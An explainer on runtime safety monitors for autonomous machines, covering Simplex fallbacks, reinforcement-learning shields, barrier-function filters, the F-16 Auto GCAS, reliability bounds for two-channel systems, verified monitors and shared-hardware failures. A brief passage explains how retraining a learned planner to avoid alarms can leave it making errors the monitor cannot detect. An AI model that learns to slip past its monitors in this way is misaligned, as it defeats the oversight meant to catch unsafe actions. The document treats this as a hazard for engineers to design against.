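Four aircraft controlled by the networks alone flew safely but made much larger detours than necessary. Under Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft formed a traffic pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

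These results don't show whether the checks would be fast enough in flight. A laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another takes about 16 seconds, but the system chose a new command every 2 seconds. Parallel processing would shorten that time. The simulated aircraft also behaved exactly as the decision logic's model predicted, which real aircraft wouldn't.

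### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. A designer can subtract reward for unsafe actions, but the agent still has to try some of them to learn to avoid them, and the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them after training. A shield instead intercepts unsafe actions before they take effect, both during training and in use. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield can hide unsafe options when the agent chooses from a list, or replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. When the shield replaces an action, the agent should learn from both the action it proposed and the one that took effect.

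*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the first kind in small grid worlds. In one, an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. Before training, a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in the lava for each position and action. The shield then hides every action whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, which in effect keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava.

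A threshold of this kind applies to each action and doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

The calculation also needs a model of the world, which engineers may not have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns the model from the agent's experience and by default updates it every 1,000 training episodes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that also starts from sampled experience but plans for a range of possible models rather than a single estimate. Both shields have the least data at the start of training, when the agent's behavior is also most erratic.

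Robot joints take continuous commands, so a shield for a humanoid has to replace actions instead of hiding them. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to estimate how badly each action would eventually violate the safety rule if the robot then did its best to stay safe. A second network makes small changes to any action whose estimate is too high. Zhang and colleagues call this a safety filter, a term that overlaps with "shield". The agent learns its task with the second network already in place.

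They tested it on a simulated humanoid with 29 powered joints, which had to walk at a commanded speed while keeping every part of its body out of zones that represented people. Each controller completed 4,096 runs. The conventional filters in the table use a simplified model of the robot's movement.

| Controller | Runs without a violation | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
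| Conventional filter, cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Conventional filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered score and had violations in about two runs. The looser conventional filter scored almost the same but had violations in about 12 runs. The comparison somewhat favours FAITH because the conventional filters corrected an agent that had trained without them.

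Training the agent with the filter in place matters a great deal. In a simpler driving task, Zhang and colleagues trained one agent with the filter and another without it, then ran both with the filter. The agent trained with the filter scored 19.2 on average and had no violations, while the other scored 9.0 and violated the rule in 1.6% of runs. FAITH has no formal guarantee, because the filter relies on learned estimates that can be wrong.

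### The smallest safe correction

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another, which can prevent an accident but ruin the task. In an experiment in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. A filter that switched to a separate safety controller prevented the spill but stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

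A gentler filter finds the safe command closest to the one that the planner wanted. It usually relies on a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or more in safe states and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter requires

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge, h may not fall any further. Away from the edge it may fall, but more slowly as the edge gets closer. For a machine that obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the inequality becomes

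∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here f describes how the machine moves without a command, g describes the command's effect, and ∇h describes how h changes for a small change in x. The condition is linear in u, so a computer can quickly find the permitted command with the smallest squared difference from the planner's.

Suppose the planner sets the robot's speed v directly, and the robot must stay half a metre from a fixed obstacle at distance d. Then h = d − 0.5 and dh/dt = −v. If α(h) is simply h (per second), the condition is v ≤ d − 0.5. The planner asks for 2 metres per second throughout:

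| Distance to obstacle (m) | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Speed after the filter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The filter starts to slow the robot at 2.5 metres, where it has to brake at 2 metres per second squared, exactly what the brakes can deliver. Doubling α would let the robot keep its full speed until 1.5 metres, but would then demand twice the braking it has. The inequality is useless if the machine can't satisfy it, so engineers have to choose h and α to suit the brakes. (This example ignores the delays in the stopping calculation.)

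In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this kind on a real robot arm. One of two neural networks, π0.5 or GR00T N1.5, turned camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The tasks were to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. The researchers ran each combination of task, network and training data 20 times. Ranges in the table span the results for the two tasks.

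| Training demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | Safe successes, π0.5 | Safe successes, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path only | Yes | 100% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 100% | 65–75% | 70–75% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75–90% | 75–90% |

The filter prevented collisions in all 240 filtered runs. But after it pushed the arm off the direct path, the networks that had learned only that path usually couldn't finish the task. Training on the same amount of data with more varied movements fixed much of this, but the filter was still needed. Without it, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs in the sponge task, and in only 50% when the obstacles were unlike those in training.

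The filter depended on a third neural network to locate the obstacle in the camera image, so its barrier inequality couldn't prevent a collision with an object that this network missed. The filter also protected only the robot's hand, which it modelled as an ellipsoid, so the arm's elbow could still hit something.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a Simplex-style system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. The untrusted controller is the pilot, and the fallback is one simple manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g. The system continually forecasts the path this manoeuvre would follow and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain.

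Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under 10 seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

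The developers ranked the system's requirements in an order that may look odd for a safety device:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt it.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false pull-up.

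The developers therefore needed to know how late a recovery could start. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts later doesn't count as a nuisance. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

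The 2016 save shows that the design can work in service, but not how often the system starts a recovery unnecessarily or misses a real danger. Hobbs and colleagues give a reliability figure of 98%, which raised test pilots' trust, but that figure doesn't measure how often recoveries are unnecessary.

### What makes a fallback safe

A fallback must end in a state where the machine can remain. A ground robot can park and a drone can land. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can circle in clear airspace until someone takes over or fuel runs low. The whole route to that state must be safe too. Multiple fallbacks must also be compatible. Goodloe warns in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that several monitors may raise alarms at once and trigger conflicting manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground and crosses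 the boundary of its permitted area as a result.

All of this depends on the system classifying its situation correctly. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. According to the recall notice Cruise filed the following month, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

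Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because it leaves the car stopped and out of traffic. In the Simplex test's notation, the software evaluated the manoeuvre for an estimated state x that didn't include a person under the car. A proof that the fallback is safe from every state in S doesn't apply when the true state is outside S.

The taxi had also already stopped. Auto GCAS must not start a manoeuvre when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and a similar rule for cars would be to stay put after a collision until reliable evidence shows that it is safe to move. Cruise's recall changed the software so that the car would remain stationary after certain collisions. Staying put can be dangerous on a fast road, so no single fallback suits every crash.

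### When no safe action remains

Sometimes every available action breaks the rule, for example when someone steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead of the robot. At 2 metres per second, the robot may cover 0.6 metres before its brakes take effect, so it can hit the person at full speed. The barrier inequality may have no solution in such a state, and the Simplex proof doesn't apply because the robot is already outside S.

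The engineers can calculate a speed limit for doorways from the stopping formula. With the same delays and brakes, the robot can stop within half a metre at speeds up to 0.9 metres per second.

When the controller can no longer prevent harm, it can still reduce it, as Uber's car in Tempe might have done by braking harder. Zhang and colleagues also designed FAITH for this situation. When no action seems safe, its filter favours the one with the smallest predicted violation, without switching to a separate controller.

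In another simulation, the humanoid was pushed at the start of each run while standing near a protected zone. With FAITH, it stayed out of the zone in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best conventional filter and 21.5% without a filter. In the runs where every controller failed, the robot entered the zone by an average of 15 centimetres with FAITH and 16.5 to 25 centimetres with the others. With FAITH, it often fell away from the zone instead of keeping its balance.

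This behaviour reflects the researchers' choice to count entering the zone, but not falling over, as a violation. They measured how far the robot entered the zone, not how hard it would have hit someone. To reduce harm, engineers must decide in advance which harms are worse, and a formula for distance is much easier to write than one for injury.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards organisation ASTM, sets rules for designs of this kind in unmanned aircraft. This 2021 edition replaced one from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. It applies to functions that haven't gone through the usual aviation checks, including machine learning. The table gives its main requirements, with an equivalent for the plant's robot, which the standard doesn't cover.

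| The designer must | Equivalent for Rule 2 |
|---|---|
| Measure every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and allow for it | The 0.1-second checks, the 0.2-second delay and the time spent braking |
| Set a threshold that starts the recovery before the machine crosses its safety bound | Switch at 1.6 metres so that the robot stops before 0 |
| Use the system only where both the monitor and the fallback provably work | Dry floors and fixed obstacles |
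| Ensure that exactly one source supplies the output at any time | The planner and the fallback never command the motors together |
| Have the fallback's output ready when the monitor selects it | The brake command is always available |
| Detect and handle failures in the safety parts themselves | Stop if the distance sensor goes silent |

The standard also recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and avoiding frequent switching, but each project sets the numbers. It warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed component.

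F3269 allows a person to serve as the fallback, in which case the timing requirement also covers the person's reactions. If the aircraft crosses its safety bound despite the recovery, the standard counts the whole system as failed and has no separate requirement for limiting the damage afterward.

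## Why the monitor should be simpler than the component

ASTM's standard allows an unmanned aircraft to use an unverified neural network as long as the monitor and the fallback provably work. This helps only if engineers can trust the monitor more than the network. If both are equally hard to understand, the aircraft has two opaque components instead of one. Engineers therefore try to make the monitor simple enough to review line by line, test thoroughly or prove correct.

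### Checking an answer is often easier than finding it

Suppose a program has to sort a million numbers. A good sorting method needs about 20 million comparisons and fairly intricate code. A second program can check that the output is in order by comparing each number with the next, which takes 999,999 comparisons and a loop of three or four lines. The same loop works whether a textbook method or a neural network did the sorting.

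The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, because a list of a million zeros would pass the loop alone. Even for a problem this familiar, it is easy to write an incomplete specification.

Sha went a step further in a 2001 paper. In Foo's slides on the paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the checker is itself a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that bubble sort is correct but can't prove it for the much faster quicksort. Bubble sort goes through a list again and again, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and stops after a pass with no swaps. The engineers run quicksort first and feed its output to bubble sort. If quicksort worked, bubble sort finishes after one pass. If quicksort left the list in the wrong order, bubble sort slowly repairs it. (It can't restore numbers that quicksort lost.)

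Similarly, the inspection robot's planner has to search many combinations to find a short route through forty cells, but the monitor can check that a proposed route enters only cleared cells by looking up each cell once. The properties that matter for safety are often easy to check in this way. The monitor doesn't check that the route is the shortest possible, because that is about as hard as finding it.

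Perception is the main exception. If a network detects no pedestrians in an image, a checker that has only the same image must solve the same problem to confirm the result.

### Sha's model of complexity and effort

Sha measures a program's logical complexity by the number of steps needed to verify it, which depends on how many cases a tester must cover. Bubble sort is slower than quicksort but logically simpler. Reusing a component that engineers have already verified adds no logical complexity.

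The model rests on three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs. Some bugs are harder to find than others, so each extra month of work improves reliability by less than the month before. And budgets are finite, so a team that builds two versions has less to spend on each. A simple formula that fits is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that the program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. A program that is twice as complex needs twice the effort to be equally reliable.

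Sha uses the formula to test the popular idea of having three teams write the same program separately and letting the three programs vote. The table compares this with spending the whole budget on one program, with k, C and t set to 1 and on the assumption that the three programs fail independently.

| Total effort | One program | Three programs with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.7% |
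| 10 | 90.5% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.7% |

Foo concludes that a single program beats three voting programs "nearly all the time". This is true when effort is small, but the same formula favors three programs once effort exceeds about 22, where a single program is about 96% reliable. Safety-critical software has to be far more reliable than that, so the formula favors voting there. The stronger argument against voting is that no method can ensure that the programs fail independently.

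The formula gives a stronger reason to pair a complex program with a simple one. Suppose a budget of 10 is split equally between two programs, and a perfect test detects when the first has failed and switches to the second. If both have complexity 1, each fails 18% of the time and both fail 3.3% of the time. If the second is a tenth as complex, it fails 2% of the time and both fail 0.36% of the time. Sha concludes that reliability depends less on the number of versions than on having a simple, dependable core for the critical functions.

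These figures only illustrate an argument. Sha chose the formula because it satisfies the postulates and did not fit it to data from real programs. The calculation also assumes a perfect test of the first program's output, which in a monitored system means a perfect monitor.

### A complex channel paired with a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work out how much trust a simple checker can add. They start from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, which makes it too complex for engineers to claim plausibly that it has no faults. The requirement was only that it fail no more than once per 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much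 simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

Multiplying the failure rates of two complex channels can underestimate how often both fail together, because some demands are hard for both. Experiments with separately written programs have shown this. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel independently fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure on one demand in a million, but both channels actually fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times more often.

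Separately written software can still help. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight control systems, which use it, had logged a huge amount of flying time with apparently no critical failure in the duplicated parts. But the benefit for a particular system is very hard to calculate in advance.

Multiplication does work if the second channel is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail on any demand. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

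1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. Learning that fact wouldn't help anyone predict whether A will fail on the next demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

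B either has a fault or doesn't, so the probability pB needs an interpretation. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating B as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process might have produced, so that pB is the share of those programs with at least one fault. Engineers can justify a low pB with a small design, a proof of correctness and tests without failures. If the final tests reveal even one failure, the claim of perfection is false and the engineers have to replace the channel.

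### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that the assessors know pA and pB. In practice they have estimates, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails a test because somebody misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. The bound then becomes roughly

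C + pA × pB

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which makes the bound in the example two in 100,000. If the engineers then improve both channels until pA and pB are each one in 10,000, the product falls to one in 100 million, but the bound only falls to just above one in 100,000 because C hasn't changed. At that point the engineers would do better to work on shared sensors and requirements than on the monitor's code.

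Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, though they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing it at the time. *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, a follow-up by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

Unlike the reactor's secondary system, a runtime monitor watches a component that runs continuously, so the bound uses failure rates instead of failures per demand. If the planner would break a rule once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the monitor will miss a violation at most once in 100,000 hours on average. The engineers must add a term for anything the planner and the monitor share, such as a distance sensor.

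According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines similarly allow a system that needs Level A assurance, the highest level, to consist of a Level C component with a Level A monitor.

### Monitors that act when they should not

A missed violation requires two failures, one in the component and one in the monitor. An unnecessary stop requires only one. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give false actions a separate bound with its own probability of imperfection. Apart from shared mechanisms, the rate of false actions is at most

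F × q

where q is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false actions, and F is how often it would act falsely if it had one. The component's reliability doesn't appear in the formula at all.

This requirement can be demanding if false actions would be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby give one in a million as an example of the value q might need. Testing can relax the requirement. If failure-free tests support a value of about one in 1,000 for F, a similar value for q may be enough.

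These bounds cover faults in the monitor's design but not noisy readings, which often cause false alarms even when the monitor is correct.

### Bugs in monitors

The monitor for Rule 1 (the robot never enters a restricted cell without prior clearance) is so short that a reviewer is unlikely to miss a bug in it. General tools that accept any formula are much longer, and they have bugs.

MonPoly is an established tool that monitors properties written in first-order temporal logic with deadlines. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* presents VeriMon, a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm written to check MonPoly. The paper proves the simplified algorithm correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a human-written proof. The definitions and proofs came to about 3,000 lines, and Isabelle generated the executable monitor from them.

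The researchers fed the same random formulas and traces to VeriMon and two unverified monitors and looked for differences. For each combination of settings, they generated 1,000 formulas and four traces per formula. They found two errors in MonPoly, one of the unverified monitors. It reported a violation at a position after the end of the trace, and it gave a wrong answer for a particular form of rule. The second error came from a heavily optimised part of the code.

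The other tool, DejaVu, differed from the standard meaning of the logic in three ways, which Schneider and colleagues describe as arguably less severe. One could still matter, because DejaVu reported no violation when a rule required a certain event about item 24 and that event never happened in the trace.

The proof helped the researchers find these bugs indirectly, by giving them a reference they could trust. It also meant accepting a slower monitor. On one formula, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. A later version, which Basin, Dardinier and colleagues describe in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, adds verified optimisations and accepts more kinds of rule. Tests against it revealed more previously unknown bugs in MonPoly.

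VeriMon isn't verified from end to end. It uses MonPoly's unverified code to read formulas and logs, and about 130 more lines of unverified code connect the parts.

### Proving each monitor that NASA's Copilot generates

Copilot is a stream-based language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones. An engineer writes equations, and a compiler translates them into C. A bug in the compiler can make the C program wrong even if the equations are right.

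Scott, Dodds and colleagues built a tool called CopilotVerifier to detect when the C program compiled from a monitor's equations doesn't match them (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)*, 2023). Proving the whole compiler correct would have taken a team several years, so the tool checks one monitor at a time. It proves that the equations and the C program start in matching states, still match after any single step, and raise the same alarms. They therefore match for the whole run.

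One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings. The proof for a single step consists of 44 small goals, and an automatic solver proves all of them. Thirty of the goals only establish that the program stays within its intended memory.

When Scott and colleagues ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples, some proofs failed and exposed bugs in Copilot. A few were memory errors, others were incorrect C code, and in some cases the C program computed something different from the equations. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, by Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), gives the example of Copilot's sign function, which should return 0 when its input is 0. The C version returned 1, so a monitor that used this function to check whether a drone was climbing could have reported a climb while the drone was hovering. Copilot's developers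 have fixed all the bugs the tool found.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. One monitor warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supplemented CopilotVerifier's proof with random tests for crashes and excessive use of time or memory.

Engineers still have to trust a good deal of software:

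- **The C compiler.** CopilotVerifier examines the program with the compiler's optimisations switched off, although engineers may switch them on for the version that flies.
- **The solver's model of the program.** The tool relies on other software to translate the C program and the equations into logic correctly.
- **Arithmetic with decimals.** The proof shows that both versions apply the same operations in the same order, not that rounding errors are harmless.
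- **The response to an alarm.** Engineers write this code themselves, and the proof assumes that it doesn't corrupt the monitor's memory.

Scott and colleagues completed the tool in just under a year. Every later monitor benefits from that work, usually without extra effort from the engineer.

### Moving the burden of verification

Luckcuck warns that a monitor made purely of software only shifts the burden of verification from the component to the monitor. That is true, but engineers can choose a monitor that is easier to verify. For Rule 1, they would verify one line of logic and a list of clearances instead of a neural network with perhaps millions of weights. The shift is worthwhile as long as the monitor stays small.

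Monitors tend to grow, however, because people add a rule or an exception after each incident. Sha's postulates apply to the monitor as much as to the component. If the monitor also estimates the robot's position, combines three sensors and predicts where people will walk, it may become nearly as hard to verify as a conventional planner.

The objection is strongest when the monitor runs on the same computer and uses the same sensors as the component. Even proving the monitor's code correct would not protect it from a fault in the shared computer or sensors. The next section covers separate hardware, which partly solves this problem.

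### Simple rules that miss the hazard

A small monitor usually has a crude rule. The plant's engineers could replace Rule 2 (the robot can always stop before the nearest obstacle) with "stay two metres from everything". This rule needs no model of the brakes, but the robot could never pass through a doorway. If the engineers reduce the distance to 20 centimetres, the robot can get through, but at full speed it can't stop in time. The stopping formula is better both at letting the robot through and at making it stop in time, but it needs a few more inputs and some assumptions about the brakes.

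Littlewood and Rushby discuss an incident that shows what can happen to a crude monitor in service. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power because the tanks that fed the engines were running dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel between tanks, but the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps.

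A simpler device measured the fuel levels independently and could raise an alarm when they fell too low. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored this alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, because the main computers had more sensor data and could estimate fuel levels more accurately. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

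Investigators recommended that the simple device always be able to trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby also suggest checking how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. This check would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight, and they expect few false alarms. It is no more complicated than a check for low fuel, and it describes the danger better.

They also advise engineers to take a monitor's rules from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the component's software requirements. Critical software usually meets its requirements even when the system fails, because the mistake is often in the requirements.

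### When the specification itself is wrong

In May 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, went through a series of stalls. An onboard monitor checked one of the aircraft's data connections for faults, and it treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore a sign of bad data. But the aircraft was rolling that fast. The monitor reported a fault, an automatic reset followed, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they struggled to recover.

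Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its specification required, so it didn't fail. Their probability of imperfection wouldn't have covered this accident, and a proof of the monitor's code would have succeeded. They doubt that a much better monitor was possible with the data available, and think the designers should have considered a more fault-tolerant data connection instead.

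Scott and colleagues distinguish between verifying a monitor and validating it. Engineers verify a monitor by showing that its code matches the specification, and validate it by showing that the specification expresses what they intended. CopilotVerifier only does verification.

Tools can catch some errors in a monitor's specification. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (2022) describes an extension to a stream-based language that lets engineers state what they assume about the inputs and what they expect of the monitor's output. A solver then tries to prove that the expectations always hold. The paper reports that researchers found safety-critical errors when they applied this to aviation specifications, ranging from wrong default values to complex mistakes in algorithms.

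A wrong default value can disable even a one-line monitor. In the Lola version of Rule 1, the expression `seen[-1, false]` makes `false` the initial value of the bit that records a clearance. If an engineer types `true` instead, `seen` is true from the first step onward and the monitor never raises an alarm. CopilotVerifier's approach wouldn't catch this error, because the compiled program would match the faulty line. But if the engineer also specifies that `seen` is false until the first clearance, the solver finds the contradiction.

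The engineer has to think of that expectation and get it right. On Flight 903, the same person might have written the 40-degree limit into both the rule and the expectation.

### Retraining the component

Developers may retrain a neural network many times after the monitor is in place. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, study how retraining changes the interaction between the network and the conventional components around it. They point out that a network's learning could, in theory, make error checks less effective.

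Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that a monitor catches 90 of the planner's 100 wrong commands in every million. The developers then retrain the planner:

| Planner | Wrong commands per million | Caught | Let through | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Retrained, version 1 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Retrained, version 2 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |

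The errors that Version 1 of the planner no longer makes are mainly blatant ones, which the monitor was good at catching. The monitor therefore catches a smaller share of the errors that remain, but the system as a whole is slightly safer. Version 2 also avoids those blatant errors, but it makes some new ones that the monitor can't detect. It makes a fifth as many errors as the original planner, yet the system lets through 50% more than it did with the original.

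Anyone who tested only the planner would approve version 2. So would anyone who multiplied the planner's new error rate by the monitor's old miss rate, which gives two missed errors per million instead of 15.

The danger is greatest if developers train the planner to avoid alarms, because this rewards the planner only for eliminating errors that the monitor can detect. But training with a safeguard in place can also help, as it did in the FAITH driving task described earlier.

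None of this affects a monitor that checks Rule 1 exactly, because it catches every entry without clearance whatever the planner has learned. Littlewood and Rushby's bound also still holds after retraining. It already covers the worst case for an imperfect monitor, so the engineers only have to measure the planner's new failure rate. If a monitor catches some percentage of errors, like those for the runway network, they have to measure that percentage again after every retraining.

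### Using one learned model to check another

When nobody can write a rule, developers can train the monitor instead. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component and predicts how risky the component's output is. If the risk is high, the system can switch to a fallback or restrict its own actions. *Safety Monitoring of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes SMARLA, which learns to predict safety violations by a reinforcement learning agent. SMARLA needs no access to the agent's internals, and it simplifies the range of possible situations to make learning easier.

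Such monitors can be useful, but most of the case for a simple checker doesn't apply to them. A reviewer can't read the monitor's rule, because it is spread across weights or other learned parameters. Nobody would claim that a learned risk predictor never makes a mistake, so pB is practically 1, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound then gives no credit for the monitor. The system again has two complex channels that may fail on the same demands. For example, a dark or blurred picture can cause errors in both networks, especially if they share a camera and similar training data.

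With a learned monitor, engineers have to test the monitor and the component together and count how often both fail, which takes far more tests than testing the component alone. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, they need about 3,000 random tests without a failure. If the monitor is possibly perfect and its pB is one in 100, those tests are enough to support a failure rate of one in 100,000 for the system, leaving aside shared faults. To support the same rate with a learned monitor, they need about 300,000 tests of the pair without a joint failure, and they have to start again whenever they retrain either network.

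A smaller network takes less compute to run, and the proof tools described earlier may be able to verify it. But those tools need a precise requirement to prove, and developers usually choose a learned monitor because they don't have such a requirement.

A learned monitor is easiest to justify as an addition to a simple one. On the robot, it could watch for hazards that Rules 1 and 2 don't cover, such as a puddle on the floor. The engineers would let it stop the robot but never approve a command that the simple monitor has rejected. The guarantee for Rule 1 then holds however badly the learned monitor performs, and its mistakes can only add unnecessary stops.

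Developers can also give the learned model the hard part of the problem and keep the check simple, as in Black-Box Simplex. The robot's planner could submit its full route with the clearance for each restricted cell on it, and the monitor would look up each clearance before the robot sets off.

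## Why the monitor may need separate hardware

If a monitor and its component share a computer, a single fault can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### What one computer makes them share

Suppose the inspection robot's planner and its monitor for Rule 1 (the robot never enters a restricted cell without prior clearance) are two programs on one computer, with the same sensors. Any of six shared parts can then disable both:

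| Shared part | Example of a fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The planner gets stuck in a long calculation | The robot continues on its last command, and the monitor gets no time to run its check |
| Memory | A bug makes the planner write to the wrong address | The route is corrupted, and so is the monitor's record of clearances |
| Operating system | It crashes | Both programs stop |
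| Clock | It runs slow | The planner brakes late, and the monitor's deadlines also expire late |
| Power supply | The voltage dips | Both programs restart and lose what they held in memory |
| Sensors | The position estimate is one room off | The planner drives into cell 7, and the monitor's trace places the robot in the corridor |

The memory fault is especially dangerous because the monitor keeps running and appears healthy. If its one bit flips from "not cleared" to "cleared", it will approve every entry from then on. Even without a software bug, radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip, and this robot works among radioactive material.

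Faults that stop the whole computer are easier to handle on a robot that can safely stand still. Engineers can fit brakes that a spring holds closed unless the monitor keeps sending a signal. If the operating system crashes or the power fails, the signal stops and the brakes close, stopping the robot.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose the planner and the monitor each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. If 5% of the failures have a shared cause, that chance rises to about 5 in a million, roughly 500 times as high.

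In general, let p be the probability that each one fails and β the fraction of failures that hit both. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. For p = 1 in 10,000:

| Shared fraction β | Both fail, per million hours | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 11 times |
| 1% | 1.01 | 101 times |
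| 5% | 5.01 | 501 times |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 times |

Using better parts helps less than multiplication predicts. If the engineers make both units ten times more reliable, the coincidence term falls by a factor of 100, but the shared term falls only by a factor of 10. If β is still 5%, the true figure is then about 5,000 times the result of multiplication. Multiplication is accurate to within a factor of two only if β is no larger than about p. At the original value of p, that means only about one failure in 10,000 can be shared.

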